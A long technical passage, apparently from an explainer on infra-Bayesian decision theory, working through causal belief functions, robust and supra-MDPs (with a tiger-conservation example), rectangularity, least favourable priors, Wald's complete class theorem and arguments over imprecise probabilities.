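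| Press after green | Press after red | Chance of a second green after green | Chance of a second green after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | s | s |
| B | A | s | s |
| B | B | s | s |
| A | B | s | 1 − s |

The first light has the same distribution in every row. Each two-round history also has the same range of probabilities, from 0 to 1/2, under every policy that can produce it. For example, "A, green, A, green" has probability s/2 in both the first row and the last.

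But an environment has only one probability of green for each of the four combinations of first light and button. By the first three rows, all four probabilities are equal. By the last row, the probabilities for A after green and B after red add up to 1, so all four must be 1/2. In the recovered set, the second light therefore has a 1/2 chance of being green under every policy, although Θ allowed that chance to be as low as 0 for "always press A". The lower expectation of that policy rises from 0.5 green lights to 1.

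*proofs theorem 5* gives an equivalent form of the test that catches such failures without any search through priors. Pick a policy at random, with probability ζ(π) for policy π, and let each policy have its own utility function U_π. Write E̲_π for the lower expectation over Θ(π). Then Θ is causal if and only if the following holds for every policy π′, every utility function U and every such random choice:

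If Σ ζ(π) × U_π(π·e) ≤ U(π′·e) for every deterministic environment e, then Σ ζ(π) × E̲_π(U_π) ≤ E̲_π′(U).

Suppose that, in every deterministic environment, a random mix of bets pays no more on average than a bet on π′. Then the average of the lower expectations of the bets in the mix can't be higher than the lower expectation of the bet on π′.

For the belief function above, let U pay 1 if the second light is green and let π′ be "always press A". Its lower expectation is 0. Now choose one of the other three policies with probability 1/3 each, with these payments when the second light is green (and nothing when it is red):

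| Press after green | Press after red | Payment if the first light was green | Payment if the first light was red | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | B | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| A | B | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

In any deterministic environment where the first light is green, the payments for pressing B after green cancel, leaving an average payment of 1 if A would then show green. U pays the same under "always press A". If the first light is red, the payments for pressing B after red cancel in the same way. The mix therefore pays the same as the bet on "always press A" in every deterministic environment. Yet its average lower expectation is 0.5, compared with 0 for that bet, so Θ isn't causal.

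### The causal commutative square

The intersection test links two ways of writing the same belief, as a belief function and as a set of priors over deterministic environments. The causal commutative square theorem (Theorem 5 in Appel's article) adds two more, which both describe events one round at a time.

In one of them, the state of the world is a deterministic environment, and the agent is uncertain only about which one it starts in. When the agent acts, the environment returns its observation for that action, and the new state is the environment's remaining responses to any actions that might follow. Over two rounds of the machine, for example, the state begins as a plan with six lights. The first press reveals one light, and the new state is the two lights that the plan assigns to the possible second presses.

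The other step-by-step form does not take the agent's next action as an input. It treats that action as completely uncertain, allowing every probability distribution over actions. This form still preserves the connection between what the agent does and what it sees. If we unroll a deterministic environment e with unknown actions, we get all the histories that e could take part in. A policy π could produce only one of them, π·e, so we can recover what happens when the agent follows π by ruling out the others.

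The theorem shows that if we start with a causal belief function and translate it between these four forms, the result is the same whichever route we take. If we start with a set of priors, this holds only if it is the largest set for its belief function. Translating the set that contains just X, Y and their mixtures into a belief function and back would add Z to it. The addition doesn't matter if we care only about Θ, since both sets give every policy the same credal set.

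The theorem also covers beliefs that attach guaranteed utility to their members. *proofs theorem 5* shows that any such belief over deterministic environments produces a causal belief function. When utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the intersection in step 2 can contain measures of unlimited total size, so the proof discards the oversized ones. The smaller set that remains produces the same belief function.

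### The result is still a set

None of these translations turns a set of environments into an ordinary prior. Each element of the recovered set is a prior over deterministic environments, but the belief is the whole set.

Θ has to give the right answer for every utility function, and the worst environment depends on the utility function. A single element that can replace Θ for one utility function may therefore fail for another. In the example with one good button, if the agent has no coin, Z gives every policy exactly the expected number of green lights in the lower expectation column, so Z can replace Θ for an agent that wants green lights. For an agent that wants red lights, however, "always press A" has a lower expectation of 0.4, from X, while Z gives it 1.6.

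Another option is to average over the set. If X and Y each have probability 1/2, "always press A" is worth 1.0 green lights, the same as "press A, then B", although only the latter guarantees that number in both environments. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said it is unclear what an average over the set would mean in infinite-dimensional spaces, but she called this a technicality. Her main objection was that any average brings back the limitation of ordinary Bayesian agents, whose guarantees cover only environments that match something in their prior.

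## Transition rules with sets of probabilities

Listing a set of environments requires writing a complete rule for each environment, covering every history the agent might meet. It is usually easier to describe what can happen in a single step and derive longer sequences of events from that.

The standard model of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, though most of the literature dates from after 2000. The infra-Bayesian version is called a supra-MDP, and it gives a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state for every state s and action a. ("Supra"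 is there because its users count losses instead of gains, and the worst expected loss is a supremum.)

### Managing a tiger population

Suppose a conservation group looks after a local population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct, and extinction is permanent. Each year the group can run an anti-poaching programme or do nothing and spend the money elsewhere. With the programme, the risk of extinction is 0.06 a year. Without it, the risk depends on how well the tigers' core areas connect with each other, which is hard to estimate and changes over time. The group's best guess is that the risk is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%, so it gives "do nothing" a credal set that contains every risk from 0.08 to 0.2.

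With a fixed number of years, we can find the best policy by working backwards from the last one:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in T(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V_{t+1}(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the current year, s′ is the next state, and V is zero after the last year. If later years count for less, we multiply the second term by a discount factor γ. Suppose a year with living tigers is worth 1 and the programme costs 0.1. Over three years, the values for an extant population are:

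| Year | Do nothing, worst case | Manage | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.80 | 0.9 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.84 | Manage |
| 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 1.84 = 2.47 | 0.9 + 0.94 × 1.84 = 2.63 | Manage |

In the last year there are no later years to protect, so the programme is a waste. In year 2 the credal set changes the decision, because a group that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.14, would value doing nothing at 1.86 and skip the programme.

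The expected value is linear in p, so we can find each minimum by checking the two ends of the interval. With more states, we check the corners of the credal set if it has finitely many.

If there is no last year, V is the same function every year and appears on both sides of the equation. Grand-Clément shows that this equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. We can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. For γ = 0.9, always running the programme is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.94), about 5.84, while never running it guarantees 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), about 3.57.

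### The environments that fit a transition rule

A supra-MDP defines a set of environments, and therefore a causal belief function. If the agent observes the state, the set contains every environment whose next-state probabilities lie in T(s, a) after every history. T(s, a) depends on the history only through the current state, but an environment's probabilities can depend on the whole history. For example, the risk to an unmanaged population could be 0.08 in most years and 0.2 right after another unmanaged year.

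We can also describe a supra-MDP as a game against an opponent called nature. The agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from T(s, a), and chance draws the next state from that distribution. The agent sees the new state but not the distribution. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows nature's choices to change over time and to depend on what the agent did earlier. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but modelling the people in the house requires a set of distributions, and their behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

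A supra-MDP can also replace an ordinary MDP that is too large to write down. Suppose the full model of the tigers has separate states for a well-connected and a poorly connected population. If the group does nothing, the risks are 0.08 and 0.2 respectively; under management, the risk is 0.06 for both. If we merge the two states, the convex hull of the two risks from doing nothing is the interval from 0.08 to 0.2. No matter how connectivity changes from year to year, the risk from doing nothing given the observed history is a weighted average of 0.08 and 0.2, so it stays in the interval. The three-year policy from the table is therefore worth at least 2.63 in the full model, even though the group never modelled connectivity.

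### Rectangular sets

The backward calculation picks the worst distribution separately at each step. This gives the right answer only if the set of probabilities allows every combination of distributions across steps, a condition called rectangularity. Writers usually trace it to Epstein and Schneider (2003) in economics, and to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) for robust MDPs.

A set of distributions over histories is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' one-step conditional probabilities. For example, if P and Q are in the set, it must also contain the distribution that uses P's probabilities for the first observation and after a green light, and Q's probabilities after a red light. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle contains every combination of an x from one interval and a y from another.

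Grand-Clément distinguishes two kinds of rectangular set for robust MDPs. In an s-rectangular set, nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of the other states. In an sa-rectangular set, it can also choose them independently for each action. Supra-MDPs are sa-rectangular.

The difference matters when an agent randomises. In the earlier example, one button on the machine shows green with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. In the s-rectangular version, nature can swap the buttons before every round, but one of them must always be the good one. An agent that tosses a fair coin to pick a button therefore gets green with probability 0.5, whichever button is good. In the sa-rectangular version, nature can set both probabilities to 0.2, so tossing the coin guarantees no more than always picking the same button.

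A quick way to spot a robust MDP that isn't s-rectangular is to look for an unknown number that appears in the transitions out of two different states. The tiger model passes this test because its one unknown risk affects only the transitions out of "extant".

### Two tosses of one coin

Now take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. You don't know which, but it is the same coin throughout. A bet pays 1 if two tosses differ. Under either bias you win with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Any mixture of the two also gives 0.42, so the bet has a lower expectation of 0.42.

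If we treat the last toss as the state, the bias appears in the transitions out of "heads" and out of "tails", so the set isn't rectangular. To make it rectangular, we have to let nature choose the bias afresh at each toss, after seeing the earlier one. Nature can then use 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails:

| Rule for the bias | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails | Tosses differ |
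|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 first, then 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The second toss now repeats the first with probability 0.7, so the lower expectation of the bet falls to 0.30. To achieve this, Nature has to see the first toss before choosing the second bias. If it had to fix both biases in advance, the minimum would still be 0.42, because choosing 0.3 for one toss and 0.7 for the other would raise the probability of winning to 0.58.

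The backward calculation gives 0.30 whether or not the coin's bias is fixed, because it picks the worst bias for the bet separately after each outcome. It uses 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails, although a coin with a fixed bias cannot have both.

### What hidden states add

With single probabilities, a step-by-step rule can describe tosses with an unknown bias, because Bayes' rule turns a prior over environments into a single environment. If each bias has probability 1/2, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, and the second lands heads with probability 0.58 after heads and 0.42 after tails. The same method works for any partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees observations and the state may be hidden. In ordinary probability, hidden states therefore make some beliefs easier to write down but don't add any new beliefs about observations.

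The two tosses show that this fails for sets. Suppose a rule gives a credal set for the next toss after every observed history and matches our belief about the fixed coin. Its credal sets after heads and after tails must each contain 0.3 and 0.7, since both are possible. But a rule of this form also permits every combination, including 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails, so the bet is worth at most 0.30 under the rule. The correct value is 0.42, so no such rule exists.

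Adding a hidden state solves the problem. The hidden state is the coin's bias, the starting credal set contains every distribution over the two biases, and the tosses have ordinary probabilities. Nature then chooses only once, at the start, so the bet is worth 0.42 again. This model is a crisp supra-POMDP, a POMDP with credal sets for the starting state and the transitions.

Crisp supra-POMDPs can express every crisp causal law, that is, every belief function that comes from a set of environments. The construction is the same as for the coin:

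1. Take the largest set of environments that produces the law, as described in the previous section.
2. Let each hidden state consist of one of these environments and the history so far.
3. Let the starting credal set contain every distribution over these environments, each paired with the empty history.
4. When the agent acts, draw the next observation from the environment's own probabilities, and add the action and observation to the history.

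All the imprecision is now in the starting state, and every later step uses ordinary probabilities. For the machine with one good button, the hidden states include the environments X and Y. If the agent has no coin to toss, they also include Z, in which the first button the agent presses is the bad one.

In the other direction, a supra-POMDP produces a crisp causal law. Each strategy Nature could use to choose from the credal sets defines an environment once we average over the hidden states, and these environments together generate the law. If we turn a law into a supra-POMDP by the four steps above and then back, we recover the original law.

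Even if a supra-MDP's state records the entire observed history, it gives a credal set after each history and so has the problem with the coin. Some crisp causal laws therefore come from a supra-POMDP but not from any supra-MDP. Appel had earlier reported this gap as a preliminary, unpublished finding, and said he didn't yet see intuitively why it existed. The coin suggests that the gap exists because a hidden state can carry a single unknown fact from one step to the next, while a credal set attached to an observed history lets nature choose again.

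### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

One objection to rectangular sets is that many unknown facts stay the same over time. On the machine with one good button, "press A, then B" guarantees 1.0 expected green lights if the good button is fixed. If we instead give each press its own probability interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the guarantee falls to 0.4, the same as for every other policy, so hedging between the buttons no longer helps.

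Learning can also lose its value. Suppose one of two buttons, A and B, always shows green and the other always shows red. An agent that presses A once and then sticks with the green button will see at least nine green lights in ten rounds. If nature can swap the buttons after seeing each press, the agent isn't guaranteed any green lights. Grand-Clément uses a similar example, in which the first transition reveals which of two models is true, to show that the best policy for a fixed model may have to depend on the history.

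The loss can be large even if nature cannot see what the agent does or which state it is in. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states and the agent has no decisions to make. It earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The probability λ that the next state is the first one is unknown and doesn't depend on the current state. With γ = 0.9, the most the agent can earn is 10. If λ is fixed, the agent earns about 4.99 in the worst case, at λ ≈ 0.47. If λ can vary over time, nature alternates it between 0 and 1 so that the state changes every time and the agent earns nothing.

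*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that this kind of coupling between states is common in applications, for instance when several transition probabilities depend on the same parameter. So the objection's factual premise is often true, but not always. The people around Appel and Kosoy's robot can change their behaviour in response to what it does, so a belief that fixed their behaviour in advance would be too optimistic. Rectangular sets also err on the side of caution. The smallest rectangular set that contains a belief includes all of the belief's members, so any guarantee computed from the larger set still holds for the original belief.

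The main argument for rectangular sets is that the alternatives are hard to compute with. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in general. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The agent has no choices and earns 1 each time it is at the starting point, so the worst case is the one where it is there least often. Nature can move the agent only along the network's links, and the probabilities of moving into each point must sum to one, so nature can't choose the probabilities at each point independently. With n points, nature can limit the agent to one visit every n steps exactly when such a route exists. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether the network has one.

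Much of the recent work looks for sets between these extremes. One family, called r-rectangular, describes every transition as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, or factors, which several states can share. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, each policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst case as under the sa-rectangular version, because the values of the possible next states are the same wherever the agent is now, and so the same choice of each factor is worst in every state. This equivalence makes the sets easy to compute with, but it also means they don't reduce the pessimism. The condition on rewards matters. In the coin example, the bad outcome is heads after heads but tails after tails, so no single bias is worst in both states. When rewards may depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

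Another approach limits how often the worst case can occur. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, transitions follow a standard rule except on at most k occasions. Suppose the tigers' risk without management is normally 0.08, but can rise to 0.2 in at most one of three years. Doing nothing for those three years then gives an expected 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 2.54 years with living tigers in the worst case, compared with 2.44 if every year can be bad and 2.77 if none can.

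We can find the best policy in this model by adding the number of bad years so far to the state, which makes the set rectangular again. The agent must then be able to observe that number, which Grand-Clément points out is often unrealistic. A group that sees its tigers survive the year can't tell whether the risk was 0.08 or 0.2. If the number stays hidden, the model has the structure of a supra-POMDP, and we can no longer use the simple backward calculation over observed states.

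Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total size of nature's deviations, measured by a standard family of distances called L_p norms. They show that such a set can be decomposed into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, each of which can be thought of as one way to divide the total among states and actions. This leads to algorithms that find the worst case for a given policy, and in their experiments these did much better than brute force. Finding the best policy is a further problem. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, which studies agents that maximise their long-run average reward, notes that the equation behind the backward calculation typically fails for coupled sets, and that the best policy may need to depend on more than the current state.

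## Replacing a set of environments by a single prior

No single member of a set of environments can replace the set for every utility function. But an agent usually has only one utility function, and for that function there is often an ordinary prior under which the maximin choice is also a best choice for a Bayesian. The arguments for this come from game theory and the statistics of the 1940s, and they depend heavily on whether the agent can randomise.

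### The least favourable prior

Take two environments called A and B (the letters no longer stand for buttons), and a credal set that contains both of them and every mixture. Each mixture gives A some probability p between 0 and 1. The agent has two options:

| Option | Utility in A | Utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

Each option alone has a lower expectation of 0. If the agent chooses L with probability x, its expected utility is x in A and 1 − x in B. The smaller of these is highest at x = 1/2, so choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected utility of 1/2.

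Now suppose the agent is a Bayesian with prior p. L is worth p and R is worth 1 − p, so the agent picks the better one and expects max(p, 1 − p). This value is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is again 1/2. Statisticians call p = 1/2 the least favourable prior because the agent's best expected value is lower under it than under any other prior in the set.

The two numbers agree because of the minimax theorem. If X is the set of options, including randomised ones, and K is the credal set, then

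max over x in X of [ min over p in K of E_p(x) ] = min over p in K of [ max over x in X of E_p(x) ].

The left side is what the agent can guarantee without knowing p. The right side is what it can expect if it knows p, but p is the worst possible. Kosoy states the theorem for finite games in which both players can randomise. A credal set with finitely many corners fits this form, because nature can reach every other point of the set by randomising among the corners. The theorem also holds for infinite problems if X and K are both convex and compact and expected utility is continuous and linear in each. (Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of members can't drift towards something outside the set.)

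Convexity made no difference to the maximin rule itself, but it matters when we replace K with a single prior. If K contained only A and B, a Bayesian certain of either one could expect 1, so no prior in K would have a best expected value equal to the guaranteed 1/2.

The maximin choice x\* is optimal under the least favourable prior p\*. Since x\* guarantees the common value v under every member of K, it is worth at least v under p\*. No option is worth more than v under p\*, so x\* is worth exactly v there and no other option is better.

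For an agent that acts over several rounds, the options are policies. With finitely many actions, observations and rounds, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and the agent can randomise by drawing one of them at the start. Infinite histories do not prevent replacing the set with a single prior if utility depends little enough on the distant future, because the compactness and continuity conditions then still hold.

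The least favourable environment is easy to find in the tiger example because the transition rules let the distribution for each state and action vary independently of the others. This environment combines the worst distributions, so the extinction risk is 0.2 in every year without the programme. A group certain of this risk would fill in the three-year table with the same numbers. The same environment is the worst for every utility function under which the group prefers the tigers alive to extinct, so the same prior can replace the set for all of these functions.

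### One prior for each problem

The options L and R don't allow such a general replacement. Suppose R gives utility only 1/2 in B instead of 1. Choosing L with probability x now gives expected utility x in A and (1 − x)/2 in B. These are equal at x = 1/3, which guarantees 1/3. The agent now chooses R with probability 2/3, more often than before, even though R has become worse, because this keeps its expected utility equal in A and B.

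A Bayesian now values L at p and R at (1 − p)/2. The least favourable prior makes these equal, so p falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Here is what each of the two priors recommends in each problem:

| Probability of A | R pays 1 in B | R pays 1/2 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | L and R tie at 0.50 | L (0.50 against 0.25) |
| 1/3 | R (0.67 against 0.33) | L and R tie at 0.33 |

A Bayesian is willing to mix L and R only when they have the same expected payoff. Each problem has just one prior that makes them equal, and it differs between the two problems, so no single prior fits both maximin choices. Even with the right prior, the Bayesian may mix but doesn't have to. With p = 1/2 in the first problem, choosing L for certain has the same expected payoff as tossing a coin, although L pays nothing in B. The maximin agent strictly prefers the coin.

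If the agent instead faces both problems in the same unknown environment and chooses one plan for both, the plan "R in the first problem, L in the second" yields a total of 1 whether the environment is A or B. This is more than the 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 that the two separate mixtures guarantee, and it requires no randomization. The plan is also the only optimal one under any prior with p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.45, for example, the expected payoffs in the first problem are 0.55 for R and 0.45 for L, and in the second they are 0.275 for R and 0.45 for L.

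A single prior can therefore do better when we judge whole plans, but it still depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence. If the agent learned that it would face only one of the two problems, the prior that fits its maximin choice would move to 1/2 or 1/3, even though the agent had learned nothing about which environment it was in.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A related theorem covers many rules besides maximin. Abraham Wald, who introduced statistical decision theory, compared decision procedures by their risk r(θ), the expected loss when θ is the true state of the world. For an agent that acts, θ is the environment and a procedure is a policy. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never larger and is smaller for at least one θ. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it, and it is a Bayes procedure if it has the lowest average risk under some prior.

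Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that for every procedure outside the Bayes class, there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher for any θ. An agent can therefore restrict itself to Bayes procedures without increasing its risk in any environment.

With two environments, we can draw a picture of why this works. Plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in A and in B, so that L is at (1, 0) and R is at (0, 1). Randomising fills in the line between them, and with more options it fills in a polygon. The undominated options lie on the polygon's upper right edge. Through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on or below it and never slopes upwards. All points on the line have the same value of

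p × (utility in A) + (1 − p) × (utility in B)

for some p between 0 and 1. That p is a prior under which the chosen point is best.

The converse fails because a Bayes choice can be dominated. Suppose a new option pays 1 in A and 0.3 in B. It dominates L, but a Bayesian who is certain of A is indifferent between the two, so L is still a Bayes choice. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that this can't happen when only one procedure is best under the prior.

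Wald called his conditions weak, but the same paper describes the usual assumptions about compactness and continuity as strong. Without compactness, Bayes procedures generally don't form a complete class, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). A textbook example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error loss, when the mean could be any real number. The sample average is admissible, but it isn't the Bayes estimate for any prior, only a limit of Bayes estimates under increasingly spread-out priors. Wald dealt with such cases by adding limits to the class.

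*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) shows that the prior that fits a choice can belong to the agent's credal set, which the theorem alone leaves open. The paper treats each member of the credal set as if it were a state of the world, so that one option dominates another if it is better under every member. The theorem then gives a distribution over members. Averaging the members under that distribution gives a single prior, which is also in the set because the set is closed and convex.

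By this argument, maximality and E-admissibility, two alternatives to maximin, allow exactly the same choices if the agent can randomise, because an option that no other option beats under every member of the set is then best under at least one member.

In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that no single prior fits, yet always chooses as if maximising expected utility. That is right for any one decision problem, but the prior may have to change between problems, as it did for L and R. It also has to change for Ellsberg's three-coloured urn, where preferring red to black requires the chance of black to be below 1/3, and preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires it to be above 1/3.

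### When the agent cannot randomise

In the first problem, L and R each pay 1 or 0. We now add an option S that pays 0.4 in both environments, and assume that the agent can't randomise. L and R each have a lower expectation of 0, so the maximin agent picks S. No Bayesian would pick S, because either L or R is worth at least 0.5 whatever p is.

In the picture, S is at (0.4, 0.4), just below the line from L to R. The midpoint of that line dominates S, though neither L nor R does. An agent that can toss a fair coin to choose between L and R gets 0.5 in both environments, so it has no reason to choose S. If S gave 0.5 or more in both environments, the prior with p = 1/2 would make it a best choice, and the problem would not arise.

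Greinecker and Kuzmics give a similar example with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 black, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. You can bet on white from the first urn, or on either colour from the second. A maximin agent that can't randomise takes the known 49% chance, although under any prior at least one of the bets on the second urn wins with probability at least 50%. As with Ellsberg's Urn I, letting a fair coin pick the colour to bet on from the second urn gives a 50% chance of winning, a point Howard Raiffa made in 1961.

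The machine with one good button has the same gap. Pressing each button once is the best deterministic plan and guarantees an expected 1.0 green lights over two rounds. An agent that stays after a green light and switches after a red one expects 1.48 in whichever of the environments X and Y makes its first button the good one, and 0.88 in the other. If it tosses a fair coin to choose its first button, it expects 1.18 in both environments, and therefore under every mixture of them. Pressing each button once is worth only 1.0, so it isn't optimal under any mixture.

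It is optimal in environment Z, where whichever button the agent presses first is the bad one. If the agent has no coin, Z belongs to the largest set that produces the same belief function. Whether a single prior can replace the set may therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets we start with.

An agent without a coin can sometimes get the same benefit by dividing its stake. Putting half on L and half on R also pays 0.5 for certain. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that random prices can have the same effect in a financial market. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit. The trader's credal set gives the higher value a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the asset's expected value lies between −1/2 and 1/2. At any known price strictly inside that range, the maximin trader does nothing, because buying and selling both have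 a negative expected profit in the worst case. A Bayesian with a single probability would trade at every price except the asset's expected value. Dow and Werlang used this difference in 1992 to explain why some people stay out of the stock market.

Now suppose the trader has to place an order before knowing the price, saying how much to trade at each price. Let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the asset is worth. Compare two orders:

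- The cautious order buys below −1/2, sells above 1/2 and does nothing in between.
- The cut-off order buys below 0 and sells above 0.

Compared with the cautious order, the cut-off order makes an extra purchase with probability 1/4, at an average price of −1/4, and an extra sale with probability 1/4, at an average price of 1/4. Because the two are equally likely, the asset's value cancels out, and the extra expected profit is ¼ × (¼ + ¼) = 1/8 whether the asset is worth −1 or 1. The cut-off order therefore dominates the cautious order without using a coin, and a Bayesian who assigns probability 1/2 to each value would choose it too.

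Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version for prices that carry information about the asset and for traders with other attitudes to risk. This version requires either that no single price has positive probability or that the trader isn't fond of risk. A trader who applied maximin separately at each price might still refuse to trade, but so might a Bayesian who believed that the price always equals the asset's expected value.

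### Distributions over distributions

Some philosophers think that we should weight the members of the set from the start. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, begins with an example of Adam Elga's. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to judge how likely it is that the next item will be toothpaste. Defenders of sets say that the evidence is too limited to justify an exact number. Carr asks what would then justify an exact interval, such as 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001.

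One natural repair is to let membership in the set come in degrees, with less weight on probabilities near the edges. Carr argues that this makes the set redundant, since excluded probabilities have weight zero. The weights can then represent the agent's uncertainty about which probabilities its evidence supports, and the agent can use the weighted average of the probabilities to make decisions.

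This average is a single prior. If member pᵢ has weight wᵢ, then for every option f,

Σ wᵢ × E_pᵢ(f) = E_q(f), where q = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ.

The second layer of probability therefore has no effect on the value of a single bet. If you give equal weight to all 101 possible numbers of red balls in Ellsberg's Urn I, a bet on red is worth $50, the same as in Urn II. The weights matter only once you learn from draws. If you draw a red ball and put it back, the probability of red rises to 0.67 for Urn I but stays at 0.5 for Urn II.

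Reproducing the usual preference for Urn II takes a further rule. In 2005, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed one called the smooth ambiguity model. It first applies an increasing function φ to the expected utility under each member and only then takes the average:

V(f) = Σ wᵢ × φ( E_pᵢ(f) ).

If φ is linear, this ranks options as an ordinary Bayesian would. If φ is concave, a good expected utility under one member of the set doesn't fully make up for an equally bad one under another. Suppose Urn I holds either 25 or 75 red balls, with weight 1/2 each, and φ is the square root. A bet on either colour from Urn I then scores (√25 + √75)/2 ≈ 6.83. The same bet on Urn II scores √50 ≈ 7.07, so the agent prefers Urn II for both colours.

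The model is usually less extreme than maximin. Greinecker and Kuzmics work through the case of the trader above, giving weight 1/2 each to probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, with

φ(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / (1 − e^(−α)).

The number α measures aversion to ambiguity. At a price of −1/4, a trader with α = 5 buys (ln 3)/5 ≈ 0.22 units, and this amount shrinks towards zero as α grows. A Bayesian who uses the average probability of 1/2 buys one unit, and the maximin trader buys none.

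An agent that follows the smooth model also behaves like the maximin agent when it isn't allowed to randomise. With equal weights on A and B and a square-root φ, L and R each score 0.5, while the sure payment of 0.4, S, scores √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The agent therefore chooses S, which no prior can justify. If it can flip a coin to choose between L and R, it scores √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and no longer chooses S. So whether a distribution over distributions amounts to a single prior depends on the decision rule used with it. The smooth model also needs weights, so it can ignore an environment with weight zero, whereas maximin takes every environment in the set into account.

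### The case for precise beliefs

Precise Bayesians can accept that evidence is sometimes thin and still deny that beliefs should be represented by sets of probabilities. James Joyce objects to their view with the example of a coin whose bias you know nothing about. If you treat every bias as equally likely, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you really know enough to call betting on the die a mistake.

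Carr answers that you don't, and that a precise belief doesn't require you to. You can have the belief and be unsure whether your evidence justifies it. This is a good answer to the charge of claiming knowledge you lack, but it doesn't change how you should bet. If each bet pays $100, an expected utility maximiser still values the bet on the coin about 17 cents higher.

A second argument draws on a common view of belief, on which an agent's beliefs are whatever best explains and justifies its behaviour. Carr points out that, on this view, sets are a needless complication if rational agents always act as if they had precise beliefs. The complete class theorem does not show that they do, because it only provides a prior for each problem. To explain the maximin choices in the two separate problems with L and R, we need either one set or two different priors. Precise Bayesians can reply that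 the agent ought to treat its whole life as a single problem. But the prior that fits its maximin plan would then depend on every bet it expected to face, which makes it hard to see that prior as a response to evidence about the environment.

They might also say that imprecision is merely poor access to one's own exact beliefs. Katie Steele replies, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some member of the set would then make all of the agent's rational choices optimal. No member makes all the choices in Ellsberg's pattern optimal.

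Another defence of sets, from Mark Kaplan, is that being undecided between two options differs from finding them equally good. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to one option makes you prefer it, but if you are undecided, it may not. This supports rules such as maximality, which can leave both options open, but not maximin, which assigns every option a number, so that an extra dollar breaks any tie.

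Carr's question about the exact interval has a partial answer in terms of guarantees. An agent that doesn't know where the edge of its set should be can choose a larger set, which is cautious for the same reason that rectangular sets are. An agent with a single prior has no comparably cautious choice, because moving probability from one environment to another makes some options look better and others worse.

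Even so, an agent with a set might reasonably settle on one of its members. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise belief to a precise one, but never the other way round. Their argument concerns the accuracy of beliefs, so an agent that wants to keep its guarantees also has to check which choices its new prior permits. In the first problem, an agent that settles on p = 1/2 may choose L and get nothing in B.

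## Updating a set of probabilities

So far, the agent has chosen a whole policy before observing anything. It may also have to choose partway through, after some observations. This makes no difference for a Bayesian, because the policy that was best at the start is still best after any observation with positive probability. But with a set of probabilities, the most obvious way to update can lead an agent to abandon its plan after an observation that the plan already allowed for.

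### Conditioning each member of the set

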